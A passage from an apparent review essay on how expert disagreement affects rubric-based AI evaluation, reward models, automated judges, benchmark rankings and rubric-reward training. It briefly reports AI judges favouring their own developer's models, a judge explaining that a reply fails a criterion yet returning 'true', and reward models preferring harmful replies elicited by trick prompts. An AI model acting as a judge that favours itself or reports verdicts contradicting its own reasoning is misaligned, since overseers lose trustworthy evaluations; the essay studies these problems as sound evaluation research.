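The reward model would score D highest, although 60% of physicians prefer A to D. D may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But D wins only because the comparisons include C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. The Borda count thus violates Arrow's requirement that the order of two options depend only on how people compare those two. In practice, the mix of weak answers that developers include in the comparisons can determine which strong answer wins.

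People can also influence the result by misstating their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank D below C, D's count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win with 0.60. Experts who feel strongly about an issue would have a reason to exaggerate, and no one could tell from the recorded choices that they had.

The Borda count gives little weight to how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, while a minority needs the information badly. Suppose that mentioning the grant leaves each of the 80% who don't need it one unit worse off and each of the other 20% ten units better off. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, so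 the chatbot learns to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always a fault, because catering to the people with the strongest views can be dangerous.

More data would not solve this, because provably no method can always recover the order of average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited comparisons. The order learned from choices does match the order of average benefit when the hidden differences behave like independent random noise that affects every answer in the same way. But disagreement between physicians with different aims affects some answers much more than others. Fitting a model to numerical scores does recover the average, which is an advantage if experts use their scales comparably.

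Siththaranjan and colleagues studied such a mixture in real data. They used a public data set from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful of two replies in one half and the more harmless in the other. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested whether the models preferred a safe reply or a harmful one that a user had obtained with a trick prompt.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
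|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of the tests. A rater who cared mainly about avoiding harm would hardly accept that as their own standard. (The paper also proposes reward models that keep the spread of opinion, an approach that a later section discusses.)

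### Consistent and acceptable standards

A combined standard can be consistent even if no expert endorses it. A scores well above B under the average weights for the chest-pain rubric, but slightly below B under the family doctor's own weights. Adding a hundred like-minded colleagues for each physician would make the average more stable, but half of the panel would still disagree with it.

Experts may nevertheless accept a standard that they would not have written, as the annotators in the business-school study did with the automated rubrics. Agreement statistics don't measure this acceptance. Researchers can test for it by showing experts the combined rubric's rankings, especially where these differ from the experts' own, and asking whether they would be content for a model to follow them.

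Dawes describes a dispute in which people accepted a result without agreeing on how to weight the criteria. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate bullets on each: stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally. The City Council and the other parties accepted the bullet that scored highest.

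Any positive weights would have favoured the winning bullet over the existing one, because it had more stopping power and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. In the chest-pain example, D likewise beats A because it meets the criterion that A meets and one more, with no added fault. Physicians who agree on the verdicts and on which criteria count in an answer's favour can accept that ranking whatever weights they prefer. D and C are harder to compare, since D sends the man to hospital and C lists the warning signs. Ranking them in a rubric requires deciding which of the two matters more.

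## Scoring against criteria or comparing two answers

In comparative judgment, experts choose the better of two answers. A physician can compare two answers about chest pain this way without listing criteria or awarding points. Experts might agree with each other more under this method because they make only one choice, whereas with a rubric they can disagree about the criteria, the weights and whether an answer meets each criterion.

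### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn such choices into measurements. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. The impression that a handwriting sample makes on a judge must therefore vary around some typical value. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions of all samples vary equally and independently, and the distance between the typical values of two samples is

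$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,x_{12}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the impressions, and $x_{12}$ is the z-score for the share of comparisons in which judges prefer sample 1. If they prefer it in 75% of comparisons, $x_{12}$ is 0.67 and the samples are 0.95$\sigma$ apart. If they prefer it half the time, the distance is zero.

Researchers now mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. It is the formula that reward models use, as the previous section described. Rearranging it gives

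$$\ln\frac{P(a \succ b)}{1-P(a \succ b)} = u(a) - u(b)$$

so the difference between two answers' values is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If physicians prefer D to A by three to one and A to C by two to one, the model predicts that they would prefer D to C by six to one, even if nobody has compared those two. With many answers, software finds the values at which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Judges who differ only in leniency make the same choices, so level noise disappears.

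The scale can hide differences in standards. In the previous section, three physicians ranked A, B and C in ways that produced a cycle. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three answers the same value, as it would if the physicians had tossed coins. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments of handwriting or composition unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Diederich's five schools of essay readers were split in roughly that way.

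### Comparing essays

In 2004, Alastair Pollitt proposed comparative judgment as an alternative to marking exams. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) gives the argument that an overall judgment is sometimes better than adding up "micro-judgements", which tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity. The reported reliabilities for comparative judgment were nevertheless very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and found a reliability of 0.97.

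Such figures describe the scale built from all the judges' comparisons, not how often two judges agree. The usual coefficient estimates the share of the variance in essays' scores that isn't due to error, and it rises as judges make more comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues, cited in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), analysed 49 data sets and found that each essay needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

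The 0.97 is probably also too high, because the software used earlier results to choose each pair, which inflates the coefficient. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) analysed 150 English essays written by school pupils and compared by two groups of examiners. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, yet the scores from random pairing better predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments.

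Benton and Gallacher also tested whether seeing two essays side by side improves examiners' judgment. Seventeen other examiners had marked the same essays in the ordinary way, using a mark scheme. For each comparison in the random-pairing study, the researchers took the marks one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then fitted the same kind of model to these artificial choices, and the resulting scores predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. The benefit of comparative judgment here came from collecting many quick judgments and analysing them together, and using a mark scheme had not made the examiners' judgments worse.

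If so, simpler criteria and more markers should work too. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had examiners place essays in broad levels for content and for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within each level. Three markers per essay took about 157 hours for 1,000 essays, close to the 149 hours that one marker needs with the full scheme. Their combined scores had a reliability of 0.84 and correlated at 0.71 with the pupils' marks on another essay. Comparisons needed ten judgments per essay, or 304 hours, to reach the same correlation. The essays and reliability formulas differed between methods, so the time saved is better established than any difference in quality.

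### Lawyers using both methods

Essay markers work with descriptions of levels, whereas AI rubrics consist of many small criteria. *JudgmentBench*, the study of legal work by Yang and colleagues, tests such rubrics more directly. It uses 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising an indemnification clause or finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

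The researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate answers. Each answer had the same target level on all six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions per task and level, and a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the approach for realism.

The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

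| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order (win rate) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 57% | 91% |
| Median time for one score or one comparison | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

For rubrics, the win rate is the share of cases in which a lawyer gave the higher-level answer more points, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

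The gap in rank correlation looks much larger than the gap in win rates because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority will match it about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will match it about 64% of the time. The table's pooled figures, 91% and 57%, are close to these predictions. The correlation is also coarse, because with only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. A benchmark that pools many lawyers' judgments would get something like the larger gap, while someone who asks one lawyer to compare two drafts would get the smaller one.

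Adding more lawyers would not necessarily fix the rubrics, because pooled rubric scores settle on whatever order the criteria favour, which may not be the intended one. About three-quarters of the time, answers from different levels received the same points on a criterion. When the points for an excellent and an intermediate answer differed, the excellent one got more in only 57% of cases. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness, so they couldn't reward an answer for covering a point well.

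### Longer answers and intended quality

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a program that only counted words would have picked it more often than any of the lawyers did. All eight automated judges tested also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but length may have helped them too.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer was the same, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one to make it the longer of the two. The share of choices in favour of the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers then assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

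$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The part associated with length, $L$, is 13.3 percentage points, and the part due to everything else, $Q$, is 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%). At equal length, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although nobody has corrected the rubric scores for length.

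The 66% may partly reflect better answers rather than bias, because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions and the rewriting may have improved the answers. Lawyers also didn't favour the higher-level answer more often when the difference in word count was larger. Benton and Gallacher found that longer school essays gained no more of an advantage from comparison than from ordinary marking. However, their examiners knew the exam well, and the essays averaged only about 500 words.

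The intended order is open to dispute because it comes from the instructions to Claude, not from client outcomes. A lawyer who preferred an "intermediate" answer may have had a good reason. Real drafts tend to be strong in some respects and weak in others. When the researchers mixed the settings of the six dimensions, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged those answers.

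The study also tested only one set of rubrics, with two to 26 criteria per task. Rubrics with more criteria on depth and reasoning might have done better. The results are good evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

The lawyers also often disagreed when comparing answers. In 66.2% of comparisons, a lawyer preferred the same level as most of the others who judged the same task and levels. Two lawyers picked at random agreed 55.3% of the time, about the rate expected if each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%). The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which probably lowered both agreement rates. Only three comparisons involved the same pair of answers as another lawyer's, so the data can't show whether scoring or comparing produces more agreement.

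### Expertise that is hard to put into words

If experts recognise qualities they can't describe, comparing two answers may have an advantage over scoring against criteria that better rubrics couldn't remove. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* quotes Hamp-Lyons describing the view that a text has qualities "greater than the sum of the text's countable elements" that only trained readers can recognise. Yang and colleagues suggest persuasive force and strategic judgment as examples of such qualities in law.

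In *JudgmentBench*, the most experienced lawyers gained the least from comparing answers instead of scoring them with rubrics. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order 55.7% of the time with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. If comparisons work by drawing on tacit expertise, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most. Comparing may just be easier than scoring, which would help novices as well. But the most senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have followed a standard of their own, such as a preference for brevity, that would count as a mistake under the intended order.

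An expert who can't explain a choice may be responding to the strategic judgment in an answer or to its length, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Researchers can test this by changing one feature at a time, as Yang and colleagues did with length, or by checking whether the choices predict something outside the study, as Benton and Gallacher did with other exam results. Few AI answers in law or medicine have comparable outside results to check against.

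### What comparisons leave out

A rubric score comes with a record of how the grader reached it. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, it ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in only 37% of tasks, worse than guessing. The record showed that better answers earned more points on the positive criteria but lost even more to deductions for faults. Without the deductions, the figure rose to 83%. A developer could then examine which deductions were unjustified and reword those criteria. The researchers had no such record for the lawyers' comparisons, however, and had to generate new answers and run another experiment to learn what the comparisons were based on.

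Comparing two answers also doesn't show whether either is good enough. If two replies to a man with chest pain both tell him to take an antacid and go to bed, one of them is still ranked higher. As Kinnear and colleagues note, the values from a Bradley–Terry model average about zero whatever the judges compare, so a set of dangerous replies and a set of excellent ones can produce the same scores. A rubric can subtract points for false reassurance, or fail any answer that contains it, even when every alternative is worse.

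A rubric also helps experts see where they disagree. Two physicians who score an answer differently can see, for example, that they differ over one sentence about calling an ambulance. If they had only chosen between two answers, they would first have to work out their reasons.

### Turning comparisons into criteria

Some researchers try to keep the advantages of both methods. Yang and colleagues suggest that experts could use the criteria as a guide and then choose the better answer overall, instead of adding up points. Others use differences between answers to write better rubrics.

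Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this during training. For each prompt, their system pairs answers from the policy with answers from an earlier version of it. A language model lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Eight such pairs produce about eight extra criteria, after the system has removed duplicates. In their example, a chemistry rubric rewards an answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers both do so and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about acidity and the other usefully explains what the reaction proves. Comparing them brings out both differences. (A later section covers the effect on the trained models.)

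In this procedure, a language model decides which differences between the answers matter and how much, and no expert chooses between them. The new criteria therefore reflect the model's standard. The mathematical argument for the method also depends on there being a single true list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. If experts hold different standards, there may be several lists, and a criterion that completes one could contradict another.

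Other projects that Yang and colleagues cite train a model to write rubrics that fit people's recorded choices. Such a model would learn people's biases along with their expertise. In *JudgmentBench*, a statistical model could partly predict the lawyers' choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. But if a rubric derived from those choices contained a criterion such as "the answer is longer", a lawyer could read it and remove it.

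## What disagreement does to benchmark scores and automated judges

Developers usually check an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with an expert's. When experts disagree, no judge can match all of them, so even an ideal one will fail part of this check. Disagreement can also make a benchmark score depend on which experts wrote the rubrics, even if the score is averaged over thousands of verdicts and looks very precise.

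### The agreement ceiling

Suppose 80% of physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion and 20% would say that it doesn't. Two physicians picked at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random physician 80% of the time, and no judge can do better. If $p_i$ is the share of experts who would mark case $i$ as met, and bars mark averages over all cases, then

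$$\text{agreement between two experts} = \overline{p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2}$$

$$\text{agreement ceiling} = \overline{\max(p_i,\;1-p_i)}$$

The ceiling is the highest agreement a judge can reach with one expert's labels. In HealthBench, where two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases, the ceiling is between 77.5% and 87.1%. It would be 77.5% if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of the cases and unanimous on the rest, and 87.1% if they split about 87 to 13 on every case. Two graders per case are too few to show which figure is closer.

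Three studies compare an automated judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, so the researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) used HealthBench's rubrics and GPT-4.1 judge to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, after checking the judge on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. In *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui et al., 2025), a jury of three models rated medical texts from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the researchers compared its ratings with clinicians' on 56 texts.

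| Study | Measure | Between experts | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, with half credit when only one grader calls a tie | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 |
| Bedi and colleagues | ICC | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Macro-F1 weights agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met" equally, however rare either verdict is. For two equally lenient physicians, it is the average of how often one agrees when the other says "met" and how often one agrees when the other says "not met". In the full HealthBench data, these rates are about 85% and 51%, which average to 0.68, in line with the table.

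Labels from several experts allow a more demanding test, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models voted on whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. Their majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the result shows that the models' vote was about as good as one physician's judgment and possibly better.

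The ceiling also depends on which cases a benchmark includes. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each of which one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time, while the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, so models have a real gap to close on these clear cases. But before the discussions and without any selection, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of this early disagreement to one researcher misreading the proposal, which was easy to fix. They attribute another 21% to researchers giving different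 weights to qualities such as importance and novelty, which rereading wouldn't change.

### Why reaching the ceiling isn't enough

A judge that marked every HealthBench criterion as met, without reading the replies, would agree with a physician on 77.0% of verdicts, only half a percentage point less than another physician would. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, though, because it would never mark a criterion as unmet.

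Other measures of agreement can also make a poor judge look good. In MedHELM, BERTScore, a program that measures how similar a text is to a reference text, reached an ICC of 0.44 with the clinicians' ratings. That is slightly higher than the clinicians' ICC with one another, although the program checks neither dosages nor diagnoses. The jury's ICC was higher than the clinicians' on answers to patients' questions (0.63 versus 0.52) but lower on consultation notes (0.31 versus 0.46). The sample was so small that the jury's overall ICC has a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.69.

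MedHELM's comparison also favours the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the average of at least two clinicians, but compared the clinicians with each other in pairs. An average is less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. Their ICCs describe the average of two raters, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, the clinicians' 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between individual clinicians. If a third clinician replaced the jury and was compared with the average of two others, the expected ICC would be about 0.50. The jury's 0.47 is therefore about what one more clinician would have achieved, and doesn't show that the jury was better than clinicians.

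On GDPval's measure, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the automated grader's 65.7% is less impressive than it looks. The automated grader agreed least with the professionals when it assessed OpenAI's own more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own answers. Two human experts may disagree just as often without favouring any one company. The average agreement rate can be the same in both cases, but only a bias towards one company's models moves them up the ranking.

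A judge may also miss omissions almost completely. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with a single error. They counted how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the accurate one. Guessing would give this result half the time. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when the copy left something out. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians noticed omissions about as often as other errors.

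The judge caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most omissions. A rubric also gives the judge a list to check, with criteria such as "names warning signs", but it helps only with omissions that the rubric's author thought of.

### Judges that agree with one another

Developers often combine several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. A model wrote a pitch to investors for a company that would sell after-school tutoring in China. Claude 4.5 Opus scored the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.9, and both commented on how professional it looked. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the researchers had each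 judge write down background knowledge about the subject before scoring, Claude's score dropped to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

Across many writing tasks, this extra step made the judges agree less. For answers by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from surface features such as fluency and formatting. They may be right, but each judge also wrote its own rubric in the new procedure, which reduces agreement by itself. In a further test, giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, restored 62% of the total agreement. So some of the judges' apparent agreement about quality is agreement about what to score.

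Related models may also share habits. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that three Claude models agreed with each other more closely about news summaries (average weighted kappa of 0.71) than three small models from different companies did (0.58). The Claude models were also larger on average, which may account for some of the gap.

Two of their judges made the same mistake on a HealthBench criterion that is met only if a reply does not ask the user for more information. Both marked it as met for a reply that consisted entirely of questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion but still returned "true". A developer who looked only at the verdicts would have seen that the judges agreed.

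### Whether clearer rubrics bring judges closer to experts

If judges disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, rewording it should reduce the disagreement. Han and Kim tested a way to do this without human labels. Five judges applied a rubric to a sample of answers, and an editor model rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. Where possible, the editor added examples of answers that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of other criteria. Han and Kim then measured how well the judges agreed with one another and with people on three data sets.

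| Data set | Agreement among judges (alpha), before → after | Agreement with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 (Kendall's tau) |
| HealthBench | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 (macro-F1) |
| Chat about set topics | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 (Spearman correlation) |

On news summaries, the judges agreed with one another clearly more often after the edits, but no more often with the experts. Rewriting the other criteria hardly changed agreement among the judges, so choosing the contested ones mattered. No other change in the table was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Han and Kim plausibly explain the lack of improvement against the experts by noting that the editor could settle an ambiguous criterion in several ways and had no information about how the human raters had understood it, so it may have led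 all five judges to the same wrong reading.

The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the confidence interval for news summaries includes a gain of up to 0.02 in agreement with experts. On HealthBench, the edits affected only five of the 34 criteria and 15% of the cases. The instructions around the criteria mattered more on that benchmark, where OpenAI's official grading prompt lowered the same judges' macro-F1 from 0.681 to 0.619.

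Explicit guidance worked better in other studies, usually when it included information about the standard that people had used. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rubrics that human raters had used for school essays. It then added context and three essays with high, medium and low human scores, and asked about each criterion separately. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human raters for quality of ideas rose from 0.47 to 0.55. The result varied by model, and Llama 3.1's correlation for organisation fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.53. Unlike Han and Kim's examples, which showed only what the judges already agreed on, scored essays show a judge what people meant by a good answer.

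An official answer can do the same. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores and differences between judges for only 0.2%. For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the rubric:

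| What the judges received | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect on the judges' consistency, and the criteria made no measurable difference once the judges had it. This matches the earlier evidence from physicians, who agreed much more about whether an answer was correct, when they had a reference answer, than about how difficult the question was. No human graded the answers in Lin's study, so the results show that the judges were consistent but not whether they would agree with examiners. Also, most questions for which developers write rubrics have no official answer.

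Written definitions can also help graders agree on matters of degree. Two models that graded the seriousness of missing medical details without instructions reached a kappa of 0.18. When Fox and colleagues gave two models a written scale, the kappa was 0.66. The models and some of the details differed between the two tests, so the scale may not explain the whole increase. The scale may also have brought the models close to clinical opinion. An outside clinician who applied it chose the same grade in nine of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other three.

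A more detailed rubric doesn't always make an automated judge more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on four benchmarks that experts had graded. Giving the judge the whole rubric at once brought its scores closest to the experts', while splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. Huynh and colleagues got good results with GPT-4o from separate questions, but they had also added context and examples. Developers need some expert labels to find out whether a longer or more finely divided rubric is better.

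### How a shared preference changes a leaderboard

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can produce a ranking that depends on who wrote the rubric. Suppose a medical benchmark compares two models, a brief one that is better at telling patients what to do and a thorough one that is better at explaining why. Their ranking can depend on which of these skills the rubric gives more weight.

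| | Brief model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for advice | 70% | 60% |
| Points earned for explanation | 50% | 65% |
| Score if advice carries 70% of the points | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Score if advice carries 50% of the points | 0.600 | 0.625 |

Five physicians write the rubrics, each for a fifth of the prompts. They assign 88%, 80%, 68%, 60% and 54% of the points to advice, an average of 70%, so the brief model wins by 0.025. If a second panel assigned an average of 50% to advice, the thorough model would win by the same margin. The ranking changes when the average share for advice falls below 60%. Neither panel has made a mistake, and the judge's verdicts are the same in both cases.

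The judge will also make some random errors, which tend to cancel as the benchmark grows. The authors' preferences don't, just as graders' preferences didn't in an earlier section. For $n$ prompts and $m$ authors, the standard error of the gap between the models is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{m}}$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the gap from prompt to prompt under one author, including verdict errors, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the gap from author to author. With the shares above, the five authors' gaps are +0.070, +0.050, +0.020, 0 and −0.015, so $\sigma_a$ is 0.035. Suppose that $\sigma_v$ is 0.30.

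| Prompts | Authors | Error from prompts and verdicts | Error from authors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

When five authors write all the rubrics, going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts hardly reduces the total error. Increasing the number of authors to 50 reduces it by more than half, but only if they don't all share one preference, as they might if their instructions asked for thoroughness. Adding prompts also doesn't reduce a systematic error by the judge, such as failing to notice omissions.

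Published rankings can depend on which model acts as the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch graded reports by AI research tools from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions, using the rubrics of an existing benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's tool led by 0.692 to 0.620, a statistically significant difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, it led by 0.810 to 0.771, which was not significant. The benchmark's creators, who used an older Claude model as the judge, had put OpenAI's tool narrowly ahead, by 0.703 to 0.693. Rankings can also depend on how results are combined. In MedHELM, DeepSeek R1 comes first by the share of head-to-head comparisons won, while OpenAI's o3-mini comes first by average score.

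The weights experts give to different criteria can affect a benchmark's rankings even when they never write those weights down. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 was ahead of GPT-5 overall. It did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did so on accuracy. Professionals who cared less about a document's appearance might have ranked GPT-5 first.

High agreement between judges about a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that they agree about the top places. Song and colleagues had three judges score 32 models, and the judges' rankings correlated at 0.99. But the models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, so most pairs of models were easy to tell apart. The correlation was only 0.72 for individual answers, and the judges tended to agree less about the better models.

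### What benchmarks could report

A benchmark can show how much its ranking depends on contested choices by publishing separate scores for them. In the example, separate scores for advice and explanation would show readers that the brief model is better at one and the thorough model at the other, so they could choose the model that suits their needs. A benchmark could also publish a separate score for criteria on which graders often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis but only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items, so a lead that comes entirely from the critical-analysis criteria would deserve less confidence.

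The benchmark could also publish the gap between the models' scores for each rubric author. In the example, this would show that three physicians' rubrics favour the brief model, one physician's rubrics produce a tie and another's favour the thorough model. Because each physician wrote rubrics for different prompts, the gaps in a real benchmark would also reflect differences in the prompts' subjects. To isolate the authors' standards, at least some prompts would need rubrics from several authors.

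Confidence intervals should treat the authors as a sample, as well as the prompts. With 5,000 prompts, a 95% interval that ignores variation among authors puts the brief model's lead between 0.017 and 0.033, and the lead looks secure. An interval based on the five authors' gaps runs from −0.018 to 0.068, which includes a lead for the thorough model. This interval uses the t-distribution to account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread among physicians from only five values. With more authors, researchers can get a similar interval by repeatedly drawing a random set of authors, with replacement, and recalculating the gap from all of their prompts.

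Such an interval can't reveal a preference that every rubric author shares. To detect one, researchers would also need a panel recruited differently. Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers. If so, the scores reflect this tendency even with 262 physicians. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, Google's search summaries, which averaged 283 words, earned 54.2% of HealthBench's points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Physicians who expected a search summary to be short might have asked for less, and the same summaries would then have scored higher.

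## What disagreement does to a model trained on rubric rewards

In reinforcement learning, verdicts on a model's answers make some answers more likely and others less likely, so disagreement between experts can change how the model behaves as well as how it scores. Some of these effects follow from the arithmetic of group-relative training, and researchers have tested others in training experiments. The experiments described here varied the judge's accuracy or the quality of the rubrics. None compared policies trained on different experts' rubrics, so they give only indirect evidence about the effects of expert disagreement.

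### Lenient judges

As the first section showed, a lenient judge who adds the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, because the group's mean rises by that amount too. A judge who spreads the scores more widely doesn't change the advantages either, because training divides by the scores' standard deviation.

Both effects cancel only if one judge scores the whole group. Suppose one physician scores answers A and B to the chest-pain question, and a colleague who always gives 0.20 less scores C and D. The scores for A through D are then 0.50, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. D ties with A, although either physician scoring both answers would have put D 0.20 ahead. C's advantage falls from +0.23 to −0.30, so the policy learns to avoid answers like C just because a stricter physician graded C.

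Leniency on a single criterion doesn't cancel out completely. A judge can't give extra credit for a criterion that an answer already meets, so leniency raises only the scores of answers that don't meet it, which narrows the gap between them and the answers that do. A judge who passes every answer on a criterion removes that criterion from training.

### Random errors change the weights

Let $a$ be the probability that a judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, and $b$ the probability of marking it as not met when it is. If the correct verdict is $v$ (1 or 0), the judge's average verdict is

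$$a + (1-a-b)\,v$$

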